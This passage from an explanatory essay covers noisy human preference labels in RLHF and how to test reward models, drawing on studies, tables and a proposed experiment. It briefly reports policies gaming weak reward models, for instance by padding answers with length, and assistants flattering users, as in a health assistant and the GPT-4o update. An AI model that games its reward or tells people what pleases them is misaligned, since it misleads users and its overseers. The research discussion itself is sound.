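A developer can then choose answers by the low end of the range. This would favour the bland answer over one that helps most people slightly and harms the rest badly. It would also discourage answers that some raters find helpful and others find dangerous, like the jailbreak responses that the combined model of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored wrongly. But cautious scoring also rules out answers that divide raters for harmless reasons, such as an unusual poem.

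A wide spread in raters' votes doesn't show why they disagree. The votes could be identical whether half the raters have different values or half missed an error. The developer should respect the disagreement in the first case and correct it in the second.

A more ambitious approach is to learn each person's preferences from a few of their choices. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer transformer can't always do this for a new person, however many choices it has, and propose adding response times. The transformer fails because it can only apply a fixed linear transformation to a summary of the person's choices, and the true relationship is not linear. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's preferences from enough varied choices, so the proof doesn't establish a limit of choices themselves, although they present it that way.

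### Filtering and relabelling

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can remove doubtful labels or replace them. Huang and colleagues did both. Their method dropped every pair that it estimated to be a tie, which raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% under simple voting to 29%, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They trained policies directly on the labels and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests scored by an AI judge. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

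| Training | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.9% |
| Ordinary labels | 43.7% |
| Extra weight for agreement only | 42.5% |
| Least confident labels removed | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates only | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and extra weight | 46.6% |

Removing the labels that raters felt least sure about achieved half of the full method's gain without a statistical model, although it slightly lowered the raw score on AlpacaEval. Some of the remaining gain may come from dropping more close pairs. To find out, the researchers would have to drop the same number of pairs by a simpler rule, such as removing those with the narrowest votes.

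The gains also varied with the model and the training method. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest improvement was on HelpSteer2 with a different training method, where the win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. But the model had scored 36.9% before training, so training on the corrected labels still made it worse.

Relabelling keeps a pair of responses but changes which one is marked as better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that reversing the labels with the weakest measured preference helped. If a reward model measures the preference, however, it can also reverse correct labels that contradict its own mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reduced this risk by giving its AI judges examples that people had verified, so its gains on every benchmark came partly from new human work rather than from correcting old labels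 alone.

It is still an open question whether dropping inconsistent raters improves a reward model. The raters Ghafouri and colleagues classed as inconsistent were also more lenient, so removing them would make the reward model stricter and perhaps also more accurate. A fair test would train one model on the consistent raters' labels and another on labels from an equally large random group of raters, then check both models against careful judgements.

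### Why choices alone can't identify a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why all these methods need more than the labels themselves. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function (what the person values) and a planner (how the person turns those values into choices, including any biases and mistakes). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

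Raters with different preferences can produce the same labels. A rater who always chooses the longer answer may prefer long answers and choose without error, prefer short answers and always choose the opposite of what they want, have no preference and click on the longer answer by reflex, or care about accuracy and use length as a poor guide to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the first three explanations are about as simple as any can be. They require only a description of what the rater does and a trivial rule, whereas the fourth requires separate descriptions of the rater's values and biases. Reversing both the values and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, but with the opposite values. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the language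 used to measure it. More labels wouldn't help either, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves.

In practice, nobody believes that raters want the opposite of what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone. The Bradley-Terry model contains one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose the option they value more.

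In practice, it is hard to tell a rater who values length for its own sake from one who uses it as a shortcut, because both are plausible. Correcting for length would be wrong for the first rater and right for the second. The test suggested earlier, telling both raters about the error in B and asking again, would help, because a rater who switches to A probably cared about accuracy all along. This assumes that people's informed choices reflect their values better than their uninformed ones. Few would dispute that assumption, but a developer couldn't learn it from the labels.

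## How can one test whether a reward model built on such labels is sound?

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training. InstructGPT's reward models matched about 70% of these. That could be because the models were mediocre or because the labels were, and one can't tell which from the score alone.

### What held-out labels can show

Suppose that a label marks the better answer with probability q, that the reward model prefers the better answer with probability m, and that their errors are independent. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its score on the test is

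s = mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)

A perfect model has m = 1 and scores q. If labels are 75.5% accurate, as the agreement figures for Anthropic's early dataset suggest, no sound model can be expected to score more than 75.5%. Solving for m gives

m = (s + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

A model that scores 70% on these labels is therefore right about 89% of the time.

This correction depends heavily on q. The same 70% would mean a true accuracy of 83% if the labels were 80% accurate, and 95% if they were 72% accurate. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same pairs tend to be hard for both raters and reward models. If half the pairs are obvious and both guess on the rest, as in an earlier example, they match 75% of the time. The formula then gives the model an accuracy of 100%, although the model is guessing on half the pairs.

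A bias that raters share does more damage, because a model that learns it scores higher on the test. In an earlier example, a quarter of ratings went to the longer answer regardless of quality, so the better answer won 70% of votes when it was longer and 45% when it was shorter. A reward model that always preferred the better answer would match 57.5% of fresh labels from these raters. One that always preferred the longer answer would match 70% of labels when the longer answer was better and 55% when it was worse, or 62.5% overall. A developer who kept the higher-scoring model would therefore choose the one that ignores quality, and a larger test set would make that mistake more likely. Accuracy also barely changed when Wu corrupted a tenth of the training labels.

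### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests call a measurement reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A rater who always picks the longer answer gives perfectly reliable labels, but they are valid only as a measure of length.

Poor reliability does limit validity. If raters judge afresh each time and repeat 68% of their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, their labels can be at most 80% accurate, according to the earlier formula for converting agreement into accuracy.

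Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters give the same answer on another day and when the wording or order of presentation changes. They also suggest comparing a rater's answers to different items that concern the same value. In their own small survey, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. Background information about raters seems to be a poor substitute for such checks. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency, although that measure has the problems described earlier. Full testing would be expensive, but a developer could repeat a small share of items.

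Repeated items are more informative if the developer records which way raters' choices change. Random changes suggest guessing or weak preferences. If many raters shift towards the same kind of answer at once, something they share has probably changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for such shifts within working sessions and after updates to the rating guidelines, while accounting for changes in topic and in the model that wrote the answers.

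None of these checks would catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Suppose one group of raters chooses an informative answer over a comforting one 80% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. The groups may want different things from an AI, or they may only disagree about what "helpful" means. Training separate reward models would make sense only if the groups want different things.

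The developer could ask both groups which answer is more informative, which is more comforting, and which they would rather receive. If they agree on all three and differ only on which is more "helpful", they understand that word differently. Differential item functioning analysis tests the same idea statistically, by looking for items that two groups answer differently even when their answers to the rest of the questionnaire are similar. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, which may be the cheapest first step.

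### Checks from outside the labels

A developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' original choices, and no single source of it covers every kind of error.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair on another day | Guessing and unsettled opinions | Habits that the rater repeats |
| The same question in other words | Choices that depend on wording | Biases that survive rewording, such as length |
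| The same pair in the opposite order | A lean towards the first or second position | Every other bias |
| Pairs with gold labels | Errors of fact and reasoning | Tone, sympathy and usefulness |
| A second judgement with ample time and sources | Errors caused by haste or missing information | Tastes and blind spots that careful raters share |
| Pairs that differ in one cue | The weight given to that cue | Cues that nobody thought to test |
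| Outcomes after use | Whether the answer helped | Effects that are slow, hidden or due to something else |

Gold labels are trusted answers from a proof, a program or careful experts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used questions in maths, science, programming and other subjects where a program can mark the answers. Four language models each wrote 32 answers per question, and the researchers discarded most questions that a model nearly always or nearly never got right. Reward models only had to compare answers from the same language model, as they do when training a policy.

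The best reward model preferred the correct answer in 69% of pairs. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably scores answers by length, did so in 46% of pairs overall and 31% on programming. Such a rule would do well with raters who like long answers, but it did worse than chance here, so gold labels can expose a bias that raises scores on held-out labels from those raters.

When no program can grade the answers, the developer can draw a random sample of labelled pairs and have other raters judge them without seeing the original labels. These raters should have access to sources and no time limit. At the hypothetical price of $10 per careful label used earlier, three judgements on each of 400 pairs would cost $12,000. This sample would measure the original labels' accuracy to within about five percentage points. It would also easily detect the gap between 70% and 45% in the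 length example if the better answer is longer in half of the pairs.

The most useful pairs for testing the reward model are those on which careful raters overturned the original label. If the model has averaged out random errors, its rankings should match the careful raters' labels on most of these pairs. If its rankings match the original labels more often, it has probably learned the hurried raters' mistakes. Overturned pairs may be unusually hard, but difficulty alone would not push the model's accuracy below 50%.

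A developer who suspects a particular cue can test for it. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes *RM-Bench*, which tests whether reward models respond to subtle changes in content and not to changes in style. For length, the developer could try the padded copies suggested earlier on both the raters and the reward model. If raters choose the padded version 60% of the time and the model scores it 0.4 points higher, the model has accurately learned their preference. If the raters are indifferent and the model still scores the padded version higher, the fault arose in training, and better raters wouldn't fix it.

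Outcomes after use come closest to what most people want from an AI, such as a tax return that the tax office accepts or a program that still works a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time, and only following up with patients would reveal the difference. The developer would have to assign users to policies at random, since people who choose different assistants may differ in other ways. Asking users whether they liked the answer is not enough, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update.

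### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Following up is slow, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts test factual accuracy, maths and safety, and whether an answer follows precise instructions and stays on topic. Another set asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green". This makes the set a good test for models trained on forced choices.

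Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the published table averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. The benchmark's labels don't depend on hurried raters, though some depend on language models. For factual accuracy, the researchers kept a label if two language models independently agreed on it, so an error that both models share would stay in the benchmark.

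Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well reward models work in use. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, the scores predicted the results well. The scores were less predictive when the researchers trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers produced much worse ones, because they came from a different family of language models than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

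Other researchers have measured the same relationship in different ways. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on labels with different shares flipped, then treated each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. Frick and colleagues used nine public reward models to train copies of one language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true standard. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

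| Study | How the reward model was used | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Picking the best of several answers | 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Training with PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Training on its choices | 0.77 |
| *R-Align* | Training | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

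Part of the spread comes from which reward models the researchers compared. The models in *R-Align* all matched 73% to 76% of the labels on one test, and differences that small can't predict much. Malik and colleagues included many weak models, which are easy to tell from strong ones. A developer choosing among the best few has a harder task. Across Frick and colleagues' nine strong models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with users' votes.

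The 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers tried many measures before reporting the best ones. They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, and they suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, a policy trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised its score by writing longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

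A high correlation can reflect a shared bias. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with earlier votes on Chatbot Arena predicted success there better than its preference for correct answers did. Voters on the same site supplied both the test and the outcome, so a reward model that favored attractive formatting would do better on both. When the researchers adjusted the outcome for style, the vote-based measures predicted it slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted it as well as before. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a higher correlation than other benchmarks by testing whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, but that correlation also depends on how one judges the final answers. None of the studies in the table used unhurried experts, so they provide little evidence of whether a reward model has learned the errors of hurried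 raters.

### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Accuracy counts only whether the better answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. In a simplified model where training can adjust each answer separately, and leaving out the drift penalty, the push towards an answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the push towards the good answer is its probability times its margin over the average, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If another reward model scores them 0.52 and 0.50, the push is 0.005. Both models rank the answers correctly, but the policy initially learns 50 times more slowly from the second.

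Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow whenever a reward model gives similar scores to a policy's likely answers, however accurate the reward model is. They tested this with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to the answers the policy tended to write. Over the same amount of training, it improved the policy less than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. They had put all the scores on a common scale, so different units do not explain the result.

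After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.51 with its accuracy on a standard dataset. The experiment included a perfectly accurate reward model built to fail, so the negative correlation is not a reason to prefer inaccurate ones. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, since a policy trained against a less accurate model stops improving sooner and may get worse. The variance depends on what the policy writes, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and badly for another.

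Some mistakes even help. Suppose the best answer scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy starts by writing the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. By the formula above, the push towards the mediocre answer is nearly 90 times as strong. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on such an answer for a very long time, and that wrongly giving it a low score can speed up learning. They therefore devised a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4.

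A developer should test a reward model on answers from the policy it will train, and check the spread of its scores as well as their order. Doing a short training run and carefully judging the results is still better evidence than any benchmark.

### A proposed experiment

The most direct way to test whether raters' working conditions damage a reward model would be to vary those conditions at random and track the effects through to the policy. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are only a starting point.

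Eight equal groups of raters would compare the same 10,000 pairs of answers, written by the policy that the reward models will later train. Each group would label every pair once, under a different combination of three conditions: five or twenty minutes per pair, pay of $15 or $50 an hour, and either having to pick a winner or also being allowed to choose "tie" or "both unacceptable". If everyone used all their time, the 80,000 labels would cost about $540,000.

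The experimenters should randomly assign individual raters rather than whole teams to groups, because colleagues may share habits unrelated to time or pay. They should pay by the hour so that a longer time limit doesn't reduce anyone's wage. They should recruit everyone on the same advertised terms and announce the higher rate afterwards, as Ho and colleagues did with their bonuses. Measuring the effect of pay on recruitment would need a separate experiment.

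The experimenters would then train reward models on each group's labels, starting from the same language model as the policy. Training runs on identical labels can differ by chance, so each group needs at least three runs. The extra response options require a loss function that can use them, and that loss function could itself improve the results. To separate the two effects, they could train another reward model on only the same raters' decisive choices.

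The experimenters would train a copy of the policy with each reward model. Comparing the copies at a single penalty strength would be unfair, because a reward model with widely spaced scores pushes its copy further from the starting model. The experimenters should try several strengths and compare copies that have drifted equally far.

Experts with no time limit and full access to sources would judge the final answers without knowing which group had supplied the labels. It would take about 780 comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 55:45 preference from an even split. People who might have asked the questions should separately judge whether the answers help them. The experimenters should decide in advance how to weigh the two verdicts if they conflict.

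They should also repeat the training with 2,500 and 5,000 labels from each group. If haste causes only random errors, the hurried group's policies should catch up as the number of labels grows. If it causes a shared bias, those policies should stay behind or fall further back, and the experts should keep finding the same kinds of fault in their answers, such as padding or confident errors.
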